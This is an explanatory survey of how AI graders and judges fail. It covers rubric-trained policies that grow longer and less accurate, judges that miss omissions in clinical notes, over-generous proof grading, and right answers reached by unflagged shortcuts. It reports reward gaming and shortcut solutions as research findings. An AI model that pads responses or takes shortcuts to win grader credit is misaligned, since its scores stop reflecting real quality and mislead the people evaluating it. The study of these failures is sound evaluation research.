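The judgments without a rubric also followed a standard, however. The prompt required the judges to rate conciseness and relevance separately, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. These instructions are reasonable for medical questions, but they penalise faults that barely lowered the rubric score. The reversal is good evidence that the two standards conflict, but weaker evidence of what users would prefer, since no people compared the responses.

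Grader errors also contributed to the decline in quality. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Using GPT-OSS-120B, the better grader, prevented more than half of the decline in each domain. The remaining decline may come partly from GPT-OSS-120B's errors and partly from the rubrics.

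The evidence that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the remaining decline is correlational. For a given prompt, responses that earned more presence-based credit during training also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But presence-based credit had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false (−0.01). This suggests that false claims accumulated mainly because the responses made more claims, rather than because each claim became less reliable. To test the cause directly, researchers would need to train policies on rubrics that differ only in the weight they give to faults.

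HealthBench's rubrics are somewhat more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Among prompts with a clear winner under both ways of judging, the trained policy won under the rubric but judges without it preferred the original model on 33% of HealthBench prompts, compared with 70% of the study's own medical prompts. The lower rate of conflict fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the prompts also differed and the policy had not trained on HealthBench's rubrics.

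A rising HealthBench score therefore doesn't prove that responses have improved overall. During the medical run, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while the overall rating judges gave the same kind of responses without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The self-internalization gap has the same limitation. It measures how close the policy has come to meeting the rubric's criteria, so it can keep improving while the responses become longer and less accurate.

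## Why graders overlook what a response leaves out

A rubric lists the facts a grader should look for, but many graders work without one. If a response to the cinema question says "It ends at 9:15, so you can catch the 9:30 bus with half an hour to spare", the grader can find the error by comparing the two times. The response "It ends at 9:15" contains nothing false, so to find its fault the grader has to work out from the question what a full answer needs and notice that the bus is missing.

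In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted faults in answer keys and asked language models to review the keys. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can check each item on the list, but to find a missing item it must first think of it, which amounts to writing the list again.

### Finding missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier by showing models both the complete text and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. For example, a model shown 117, 121, 125, 129 and then 117, 125, 129 should answer 121. A simple program could do this perfectly, but the best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%, and none exceeded 40% on the software changes.

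The researchers also had three of the models look for Harry Potter lines inserted into the poems and software changes. The models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the software. On omissions, their scores dropped by an average of 56.9%. The choice of insertions may explain part of this gap, because a Harry Potter line stands out in a poem even to a reader who has never seen the original poem.

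Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism most language models use to draw on earlier text. For each token, the model computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key for each token it can look back at. The tokens whose keys best match the query have the most influence on the result. A line deleted from the copy leaves no tokens there, and therefore no keys that could direct the model to the gap.

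To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since marking the gaps would help any reader.

Newer models do better on the easiest texts. When *Croissant Tasks* (2026) repeated the AbsenceBench test with Claude 4 Sonnet, the model scored about 98.6% on poems and 100% on number sequences, but only 23% or 45% on software changes, depending on the prompt. New wording probably doesn't explain the improvement on poems and number sequences, because one of the two sets of prompts came from AbsenceBench's own templates and both sets gave almost identical scores on those texts.

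Much more recent models still struggle to notice when part of an image is missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on pictures from which editors had removed essential parts. The models recognised that the part was not visible in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases, compared with 97.6% for people. When they were wrong, they more often called the part clearly visible than hard to see. They may have inferred the part from the rest of the picture, much as rubric graders sometimes treat unstated content as stated.

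### Building notes with one known fault

A grader rarely has a complete version of a response to compare with an incomplete one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using clinical notes. AI "scribes" draft a doctor's notes from a recording of a consultation, and a language-model judge can then check them against the transcript. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. The study comes from Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and one of the two methods the study recommends is Composo's own design.

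To test the judges, the researchers needed notes whose faults they knew exactly. They could not use doctors' notes from public datasets as the answer key, because their strict audit of 98 such notes found at least one significant discrepancy with the transcript in every one. Instead, they had a language model list the facts in each transcript that a good note should record, checked the list with other model calls, and used it to correct the doctor's note. On consultations for which people had already written such lists, the model found 646 of their 650 facts.

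The researchers then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one fault. They used 495 for the main evaluation. The copy adds an unsupported statement in 95 of these, alters a statement in 107, and leaves out a fact in 293.

Removing a fact was hard because 32% of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. A doctor might record a symptom in the patient's history and mention it again when explaining the diagnosis. Attempts to remove every mention passed verification in only 71 of 126 cases. The others often left a trace of the fact, damaged other content or made the note read unnaturally. The omission pairs therefore include 150 in which the fact is gone, 86 in which a fragment remains, and 57 in which another part of the note restates it.

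### Eight judges

The eight judge designs covered every combination of three two-way choices. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The result came from either a single run or the average of eight. All eight designs used the same GPT model with extended reasoning turned off.

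Fox and colleagues first measured how well each judge distinguished a faulty note from its complete twin:

paired score = share of pairs where the faulty note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

A judge that guessed would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

Tied scores show how this leads to over-crediting. In one design, the grader was asked about missing facts and gave a single score out of 10. It scored the incomplete note lower in 27% of omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, for a paired score of 0.585, counting each tie as half. The incomplete note scored at least as high as the complete one in 73% of pairs. Averaging eight scores reduced this to 57%.

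In ordinary use, a judge sees one note and decides whether to flag it. The table starts with the simplest design and changes one choice at a time. J is the difference between the two flagging rates.

| Judge | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omitted | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.01 |
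| Also checks for missing facts | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.09 |
| Gives a score instead of yes or no | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% | −0.01 |
| Averages eight scores | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 |

### Why the usual remedies did little

Asking the judge about missing facts raised the share of incomplete notes it flagged by 31 percentage points, but also raised the share of complete notes it flagged by 23 points. Asking for a score reduced both figures. These changes mostly affected how readily the judge flagged any note. Changing the pass mark could not solve the problem either, because the scores of complete and incomplete notes overlapped almost entirely.

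Asking the judge eight times and averaging its answers reduces random variation between them. This helps less when the judge overlooks the missing fact on most attempts, because the average then reflects the same mistake.

An explicit request to report important omissions did improve detection by Composo's own commercial judge. The judge's original prompt included an instruction that omissions were not errors, and with it the judge flagged 16.4% of incomplete notes. Deleting that instruction lowered the rate to 13.1%, but deleting it and adding the request raised the rate to 25.6%. The judge flagged 12.1% of complete notes with all three prompts, so J rose from 0.04 with the original prompt to 0.14 with the last. The false-alarm rate is still above the 10% that Fox and colleagues consider usable.

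The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that rewrites prompts. It runs the prompt on examples, shows the mistakes to another language model, and keeps that model's revision if it scores better. In the final round, two revised prompts looked better on the data used to select them, but on new consultations their paired scores changed by only +0.004 and −0.023.

However, the researchers tested the prompts in every search without extended reasoning and limited answers to 1,024 tokens. With the best prompt from the first search, the judge had to list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each, which takes more tokens than that limit allows. When they later ran the same prompt with a larger reasoning budget, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669. The failure of prompt optimisation therefore applies to judges with little room to reason.

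### Listing the facts and checking each one

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has no particular text to look for, as it would if asked "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" Fox and colleagues tested two methods that replace the general question with many specific ones.

The first method is a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model extracts about 39 important facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
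2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts, and grades the importance of the rest.
3. A judge decides whether the note records each fact, and a further check re-examines those it marks absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

The second method lists and checks the facts in a single call, using the GEPA prompt with the larger reasoning budget. The researchers ran it three times and took the majority verdict.

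| Method | Incomplete notes flagged | Complete notes flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges by paired score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.02 |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 0.22 |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 0.31 |

The single call flags more incomplete notes, but only by scoring them below 10. The pipeline identifies the missing fact, so a doctor can check it directly.

A smaller experiment, with 131 omission pairs, helps explain the improvement. An ordinary judge that gave one overall score had a paired score of 0.570. This rose to 0.634 with the list of facts in its prompt, 0.670 with more reasoning instead, and 0.699 with both. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact without extended reasoning, reached 0.786. Having the list therefore accounts for only about 30% of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. A judge with the right list can still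 overlook a missing fact if it gives only an overall score.

Averaging the separate verdicts makes omissions harder to detect. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and incomplete ones 92.9%. The gap is small because one omission barely changes an average of about 38 verdicts. With false alarms held at 2.1%, a pass mark based on the average caught 7.6% of the incomplete notes. Flagging every note judged to be missing a critical fact caught 20.6%, using the same verdicts. Long rubrics that add up scores across criteria have the same weakness.

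### One finding from transcript to verdict

Fox and colleagues follow one examination finding through their test. The example below has the same outline but invented wording. In a consultation, a doctor presses below the patient's right ribs, and the pain makes the patient stop breathing in. This is a positive Murphy's sign, which suggests an inflamed gallbladder. The complete note records the sign under "Examination" and again under "Impression", where the doctor explains the likely diagnosis.

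| Version of the note | Examination | Impression | Ordinary judge | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Murphy's sign positive" | "Likely gallbladder inflammation, given positive Murphy's sign" | Pass | Pass |
| Both mentions removed | Finding absent | "Likely gallbladder inflammation" | Pass | Flag |
| First mention removed | Finding absent | "Likely gallbladder inflammation, given positive Murphy's sign" | Pass | Pass |

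The ordinary judge passes the second version because the remaining text agrees with the transcript. The pipeline detects the omission because "Murphy's sign was positive" is on its list, graded critical, but missing from the note.

In the third version, the pipeline finds the surviving mention and marks the fact present. This is correct if the fact only has to appear somewhere in the note, but it is over-crediting if a doctor must be able to find it under "Examination". In about 90% of such notes, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the one removed. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes with a full restatement, and the single call flagged four.

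Excluding those 57 notes raises the pipeline's detection rate to 30.5% and the single call's to 44.1%, so both methods still miss most omissions even when no other part of the note restates the fact.

### What can go wrong with the list

If a fact is left off the list, the grader doesn't check it. Chen and colleagues found that models are worse at writing such lists than at judging individual items. In one test, a model was given 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". The largest model in the main series had an F1 of 0.77 when judging the words one at a time, but 0.48 when listing all those that fit. These models answered without extended reasoning. On a test of this kind, reasoning reduced GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01, which may help explain why the single-call method needs a reasoning budget.

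A list of required facts, like a rubric of presence-based criteria, does little to catch false additions. When Fox and colleagues scored notes by the share of listed facts they contained, the pipeline's paired score on added or altered content was 0.661, lower than that of any of the eight ordinary judges. A developer using the pipeline would therefore need a separate check for unsupported statements. The single call avoided this problem, with a paired score of 0.978.

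The pipeline might also have an unfair advantage, because it resembles the procedure that built the test and uses the same model to extract facts. But another fact-listing method, which used different prompts and a different model to write the list, ranked the pairs about as well. The researchers also showed a physician ten of the 35 notes on which the pipeline and an ordinary judge disagreed, and the physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. The physician did not know which judge had given which verdict, but was one of the study's authors and helped design the test.

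### Other judges and real notes

The advantage of listing facts was smaller with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving a single overall score, flagged 19.9% of incomplete notes and 2.1% of complete ones, so not every model performs near chance on single notes. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions, with paired scores of 0.96 and 0.68. On the smaller set of notes, the pipeline caught 22.1% of omissions when Gemini did the checking step, compared with 16.5% for Gemini's overall score at the same false-alarm rate.

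Results also changed on real notes written by commercial scribes. The researchers tested 87 notes with a verified omission and 174 in which an earlier audit had found no errors.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |
| Single call with a new threshold | 32.2% | 5.2% |

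Real notes can omit several facts at once, which makes an omission easier to detect but also leads to more flags on notes that the audit had cleared. Some of those flags may be correct, since the audit could have missed something. With a threshold suited to these notes, the single call had a J of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary judge. Its lead was much larger on the constructed notes, where J was 0.31 compared with 0.02.

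### Contrary results, and how people compare

Although other studies find omissions harder to detect, Fox and colleagues cite a study of mental-health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues that found them easier to detect, as measured by F1. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the different task and measure, because F1 depends on how common an error is. Suppose a detector catches half of all errors and wrongly flags 10% of good responses. Its F1 is about 0.63 if half the responses contain an error, but 0.42 if a tenth do. If omissions are more common than false statements, a detector can have a higher F1 on omissions without being better at recognising them.

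People may not share the models' tendency to miss omissions more often than errors. Fox and colleagues discuss a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the objective errors. This is only weak evidence that the asymmetry is specific to machines, because the task was different and Fox and colleagues did not test people on the notes from their own study. The physicians also missed most of the omissions, and in another study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found only 50.4% of omissions even with the source document beside them.

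## Grading proofs and worked solutions

A mathematical proof with one step missing may prove nothing, whereas a clinical note that omits one finding can still be useful. A grader of proofs therefore has to find the gap and decide how much credit the rest of the work deserves.

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and similar competitions grade each proof from 0 to 7. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) defines 0 as no progress, 1 as a trace of understanding, 2 as minor progress, 3 as partial progress and 4 as substantial progress. A proof with one small flaw gets 5, one with negligible issues gets 6, and a perfect proof gets 7.

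### Why the middle of the scale is hardest

A grader has to confirm that every step is right before awarding a 7. When choosing between a 2 and a 4, it has to judge how close an unfinished argument is to a complete proof, which requires working out whether the approach could be completed.

Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. Ana and Ben each prove that the expression is even, then stop. Ana rewrites it as (n − 1)n(n + 1), a product of three consecutive whole numbers, at least one of which is even. Ben points out that n³ and n are either both even or both odd. Ana could complete her proof in one more sentence, because one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3, but Ben still needs a new idea. A grader has no basis for giving Ana the higher grade unless it can work out how her proof would end.

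Mahdavi and colleagues point out that knowing one solution to a problem isn't enough to grade a partial solution that takes a different approach. A grader might be able to solve a problem with algebra and still not be able to tell whether a half-finished geometric argument leads anywhere.

### Credit for incomplete outlines

Mahdavi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem and a proposed proof, and asked it to find all the errors before choosing a grade. Their main test used 385 human-graded proofs that twelve models had written for the 2025 IMO and USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The researchers left out most of the proofs graded 0, which would otherwise have dominated the results.

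Gemini recognised complete proofs well but tended to grade weak ones too high. When it misjudged a proof that deserved 0 to 3, it usually gave a few points too many, and it almost never gave any proof less than 3. The researchers describe this as a tendency to credit incomplete outlines. A second test, on 90 proofs for problems shortlisted for the IMO, showed a similar upward bias.

In the main test, Gemini's grades had a correlation of 0.67 with the human grades, so it ranked the proofs fairly well. But its grades were off by 2.32 points on average, more than the 1.87 points that would have resulted from giving every proof the average grade. With reference solutions and a rubric derived from them, its average error fell to between 1.26 and 1.50 points.

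### Grading with and without a marking scheme

Competition graders usually work from a marking scheme, which divides the seven points among the parts of a proof. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested how much a scheme and a reference solution help a language model grade proofs. They collected 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes, and experts used them as a guide when grading. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

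All six models in the main comparison were too generous on average when they graded without the reference solution and marking scheme. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate, gave 0.92 points too many without these materials, but its average was almost exactly right with them. GPT-4o gave 2.61 points too many without them and 1.82 too many with them.

Without the materials, o3 gave proofs worth 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points more than it did with them. It gave proofs worth 5 to 7 points 0.8 points less. Its grades moved towards the middle of the scale, as one would expect from a grader that can't tell how far each proof has got. Since the proofs deserved only about 2.4 points on average, it gave too much credit overall.

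One proof for a problem from the Putnam undergraduate competition relied on an inequality that fails in some cases. o3 found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point when it had the materials, but called it "essentially correct" and gave it 7 when it didn't. Ma and colleagues checked the 20 cases where the two grades differed most and found that 80% involved polished proofs with fundamental errors.

The study also gives some support to the idea that a grader needs to know how a proof could be finished. On problems where o3's own proofs had earned at most 2 points, it over-scored other proofs by an average of 1.4 points when grading without the materials. But other models also tend to write weak proofs for problems that o3 can't solve, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of o3's ability from that of the proofs' quality.

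### Under-crediting by the best grader

The best grader in the study, ProofGrader, gives o3 both materials and takes the median of five grades. Its grades were off by 0.93 points on average. It over-credited 10.8% of the proofs by more than one point and under-credited 12.2%, so it was not generally lenient.

When ProofGrader gave a proof too much credit, the cause was often the proof's structure. Some of these proofs had sections and lemmas that matched the marking scheme, but their central claim was false. In other cases, ProofGrader graded a broken argument as if it lacked only minor justification.

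ProofGrader gave too little credit in several ways. DeepSeek-R1 began one proof with incorrect equations, then started again and gave a valid argument. Human graders judge the final argument in such cases, but ProofGrader also penalised the abandoned attempt. In another of R1's proofs, ProofGrader withheld the points for several parts because of a single mistake, then deducted more by counting the same mistake as a major error. When o3 mislabelled a point in a geometry proof, ProofGrader treated everything that depended on the point as unjustified.

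### When a marking scheme makes graders more generous

A newer study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), found a different effect. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors that should cost a certain number of points. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs, differing by 0.62 points on average, and then agreed on a final grade for each.

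The researchers tested 20 models. The table shows how far above or below the experts some of them graded on average, using each model's most common grade from 16 attempts. The Claude and DeepSeek models used extended reasoning.

| Grader | With reference solution and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +1.38 | +1.58 |
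| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.54 | −1.35 |

Most of these models gave higher marks with the materials than without them, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found. This may be because the researchers made the proofs by editing reference solutions. An edited copy still matches the marking scheme closely when its argument is no longer valid, whereas a proof that a model writes from scratch may not resemble the reference at all. The materials helped models rank the proofs, but across 14 models the average size of the error was almost the same with them (1.99 points) as without them (2.00).

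Ospanov and colleagues break down the errors by true grade for Gemini 3 Pro, which had both materials. It gave proofs worth 0 an average of 2.60 points too many. The excess was much smaller towards the top of the scale, and Gemini graded perfect proofs correctly. The most extreme cases came from Kimi-K2.5, which graded one proof worth 0 and another worth 2 as 7 on all 16 attempts. Without the materials, its average grades for the same two proofs were 0.69 and 1.94.

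A proof about sharing out cupcakes shows how this can happen. It relied on a graph, a diagram of which people are linked to which cupcakes, but defined it wrongly. The experts gave the proof 0 because everything afterwards depended on that definition. Gemini 3 Pro withheld the points for the definition but gave full credit for two later parts, and its most common grade was 6. Because a marking scheme lists the parts separately, a grader can easily judge them separately too. But some of the disagreement may come from the scheme itself. The researchers mention that the 2026 USAMO scheme specifies overarching deductions, so their experts may have applied a rule that the 2025 scheme did not state.

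Grading each proof 16 times did little to help, because Gemini gave the same grade every time for 38 of the 48 proofs. A method called MABGrader worked better. The model writes the best case for each grade from 0 to 7, then rates how well the proof supports each case. With this method, Gemini graded proofs worth 0 an average of 0.40 points too high, down from 2.60, but some of its other grades became about a point too low. Qwen3.5-27B went from grading 1.81 points too high on average to 0.98 too low.

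The study used only 48 proofs, so the figures for each grade are based on a handful of examples. Its newest models date from spring 2026, so current models may grade better.

### Counting a 5 as correct

Some datasets grade proofs as pass or fail instead of on a scale. The Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of proofs that people have labelled correct or incorrect, counts a proof that would earn 5 out of 7 points as correct, so some partly correct proofs get full credit by design.

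One of Ma and colleagues' marking schemes shows how much such a proof can lack. The problem, from the 2025 USAMO, asks for a proof that certain polynomials have a root that is not a real number. The scheme awards the following points:

| Part of the proof | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Use a counting argument to find two related polynomials that lack the same term | 2 |
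| Deduce that another polynomial has two neighbouring coefficients equal to zero | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial can't have only distinct real roots | 2 |

A proof missing only its last part earns 5 points and would pass, even though it never establishes the conclusion. Such a cut-off may still be justified, because people agree more easily on two labels than on eight grades. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% on the corpus's labels.

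A cut-off can also hide a grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader gives 3 to a proof worth 0, 4 to one worth 2, and 7 to proofs worth 5 and 7. With a cut-off of 5, all four pass-or-fail verdicts are right, although the grades are off by 1.75 points on average. Mahdavi and colleagues note that their single-call grader, which was so inaccurate on weak proofs, would have performed well on a pass-or-fail test.

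The lost detail matters when a developer uses the grader to choose between proofs. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different graders to pick the best one. The proofs picked by a simple pass-or-fail grader were worth 2.48 points on average, compared with 4.14 for ProofGrader and 4.62 if the best proof were always picked. Part of ProofGrader's advantage may come from its marking schemes and repeated grading, but a pass-or-fail grader also cannot rank a 7-point proof above a 5-point one when it passes both.

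### Right answers reached by the wrong method

Many problems ask for a final answer instead of a proof, and a checker that looks only at the answer will give a correct one full credit however the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often models reach right answers through shortcuts that replace an essential step with guessing, a numerical search or an incomplete list of cases. For example, a model might notice a pattern in three cases and assume that it always holds.

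The same technique can be legitimate in one solution and a shortcut in another. Trying whole-number roots of an equation is legitimate if the model covers every possibility, but not if it stops at the first number that fits when the problem requires it to rule out the others.

To identify shortcuts, the researchers had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They used some of these labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and it flagged a solution if at least two members labeled it a shortcut. No model judged its own solutions, so the panel flagged those only if both other models labeled them shortcuts.

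The panel then examined 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and harder, research-level questions. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers came from solutions that the panel flagged. Five of the models are shown here.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
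| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the most correct answers but falls to third place when flagged answers don't count. Gemini's low rate may be partly due to the rule about self-judging, since two out of two votes are harder to get than two out of three.

Shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers.

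### How reliable the shortcut figures are

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts identified and flagged 17% of the solutions they considered sound, which gives a J of about 0.44. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, because the panel's missed shortcuts outnumbered its false flags.

That conclusion depends on how common shortcuts are. At those error rates, the panel would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions contained one. Below that, false alarms would outnumber misses. The rates also can't be the same for every model, since a panel that wrongly flagged 17% of Gemini's sound solutions could hardly have flagged only 8.2% of its correct answers. The figures are better read as rough estimates that could be too high or too low.

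Some flagged solutions are also logically sound. In one of the paper's examples, the problem gives a 32-digit number that is the product of six consecutive primes and asks for the primes. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six primes that multiply to the right total. The researchers count this as a shortcut because the model searched instead of using number theory. But every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer is right. Giving this solution full credit is a mistake only if the test is supposed to measure the intended method.

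A further experiment suggests that the models could not derive many of the flagged answers. The researchers told the three panel models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. With the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models mostly abstained instead of finding a proper derivation.

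### Combining the scores of separate steps

A step checker can catch some bad reasoning that an answer checker misses. Suppose the question is "What percentage of 64 is 16?" and the response has four steps:

1. The answer is 16 divided by 64.
2. As a fraction, that is 16/64.
3. Cancelling the sixes gives 1/4.
4. One quarter is 25%.

Suppose a four-step solution reaches the right answer even though its third step is invalid. A step checker might score the steps 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. To grade the whole solution, it then has to combine these scores into one number, usually by taking the mean, the minimum or the product.

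| Solution | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four steps above | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Twenty steps, one scoring 0.2 and the rest 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Twenty steps, all scoring 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the four-step solution would pass on its mean score despite the false cancellation. Adding more good steps makes the bad one lower the mean less, just as padding reduces the effect of an error when a grader scores an answer by its share of correct sentences. The fourth step also gets its 0.9 for following correctly from a wrong step, much as Gemini credited the later parts of the cupcake proof.

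The minimum rejects both solutions with a bad step, regardless of length. But a single false alarm can make it reject a correct solution, as it can with the rule that fails any answer containing an incorrect sentence.

If each score is the probability that a step is right given that all the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is right. In practice, the product penalizes long solutions. The twenty-step solution with no suspicious steps gets 0.12, less than the 0.15 for the four-step solution with an obvious error. A developer would therefore need a different pass mark for long solutions, or a checker that scores sound steps much closer to 1.

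Both the minimum and the product also penalise a solution that contains an abandoned mistake followed by a correct new attempt, as ProofGrader did with R1's proof. To avoid this, the checker has to identify which steps the final argument uses.

None of these rules can catch a shortcut made up of valid steps. If a model correctly tests ten candidates, every step may score well, even though the solution includes no reason to ignore the candidates it didn't test. Ren and colleagues warn that such solutions can pass ordinary step checking.

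A grader called PRISM also takes the final answer into account. If it judges the answer to be wrong, it caps the score, so a solution can't earn a high score from plausible steps alone. The cap doesn't apply when the answer is right but a step is wrong, so the error can show up only in the step scores. Suppose the cap is 0.3, the grader averages the steps, and the percentage solution's steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The solution would keep its average of 0.73 because its answer, 25%, is correct, whereas a wrong answer would reduce the score to 0.3. If the grader used the lowest step score instead of the average, the solution would get 0.2 even with the correct answer.

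## How graders judge whether a source supports the whole of a claim

A response can't prove most factual claims step by step, so it cites sources, and a grader has to decide whether they establish everything the response claims. A source can establish most of a claim but leave out a part that matters, just as a proof can lack one step.

### One claim and four passages

Suppose a response states, "Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library in May 2019." The claim has three parts: who acted, what they did, and when. The table shows how much of the claim each of four possible sources supports.

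| Passage | Who | What | When | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In May 2019, Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library after two years of repairs." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Full |
| "Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library after two years of repairs." | Yes | Yes | No | Partial |
| "In May 2019, Mayor Okafor opened a swimming pool opposite the Harbour Street library." | No | No | No | None |
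| "According to the council's website, Mayor Okafor reopened the Harbour Street library in May 2019. The library's own records give the date as June 2019." | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Partial, or conflicting |

The labels follow *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). That paper labels support as partial when a source supports only part of a statement, whether the source omits the rest or contradicts it.

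The swimming-pool passage concerns a different event, but a checker that matches words could score it above the passage that lacks only the date.

In the passage with two dates, a checker that looks for a supporting sentence will find one that states the whole claim, and may stop there without considering the other date. "Partial" is the closest of the three labels, but it doesn't distinguish a disputed date from a missing one. Some label sets therefore add a category for conflicting evidence.

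### Sources that support a claim together

A response might cite the passage without the date alongside another that reads, "The Harbour Street library reopened in May 2019." Because the second passage doesn't mention the mayor, the two support the whole claim only in combination, and only if they describe the same reopening. If the library closed again after a flood and reopened in 2022, the mayor might have attended only the later event. The checker therefore has to find each part of the claim and confirm that both passages refer to the same reopening.

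Liu and colleagues' two measures allow for joint support. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is

(F + P) / N,

where N is the number of citations and F is the number that give full support. P counts the citations that give partial support, but only where a statement's citations jointly support all of it and none does so alone.

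If the response cites the two incomplete passages, its recall is 1 and its precision is 2/2. If it adds the passage that states the whole claim, recall stays at 1 but precision falls to 1/3, because the incomplete passages no longer count. If it cites only the passage without the date, both measures are 0, because neither gives credit for a statement that remains partly unsupported.

### From search engines to TREC

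Liu and colleagues used these measures to audit four search engines that wrote cited answers in early 2023, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human annotators found that, on average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Citation precision also tended to be lower where people rated the answers more helpful, so a helpfulness rating is a poor substitute for checking the sources. The researchers suggest that engines which copied closely from webpages cited accurately but included text that was less relevant.

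ALCE, a benchmark from the same year, also measures citation recall and precision, but it checks support with a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one text follows from another. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search systems, later adopted the three support labels. The US standards institute NIST provides human judges for TREC. Developers also use support labels as rewards in training.

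### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 submissions that answered 36 questions. The human judges and GPT-4o each read a sentence from an answer and the first passage that sentence cited, then chose full, partial or no support. Reading only one passage kept the cost down, but neither could give full credit to a sentence that needed several passages together to support it.

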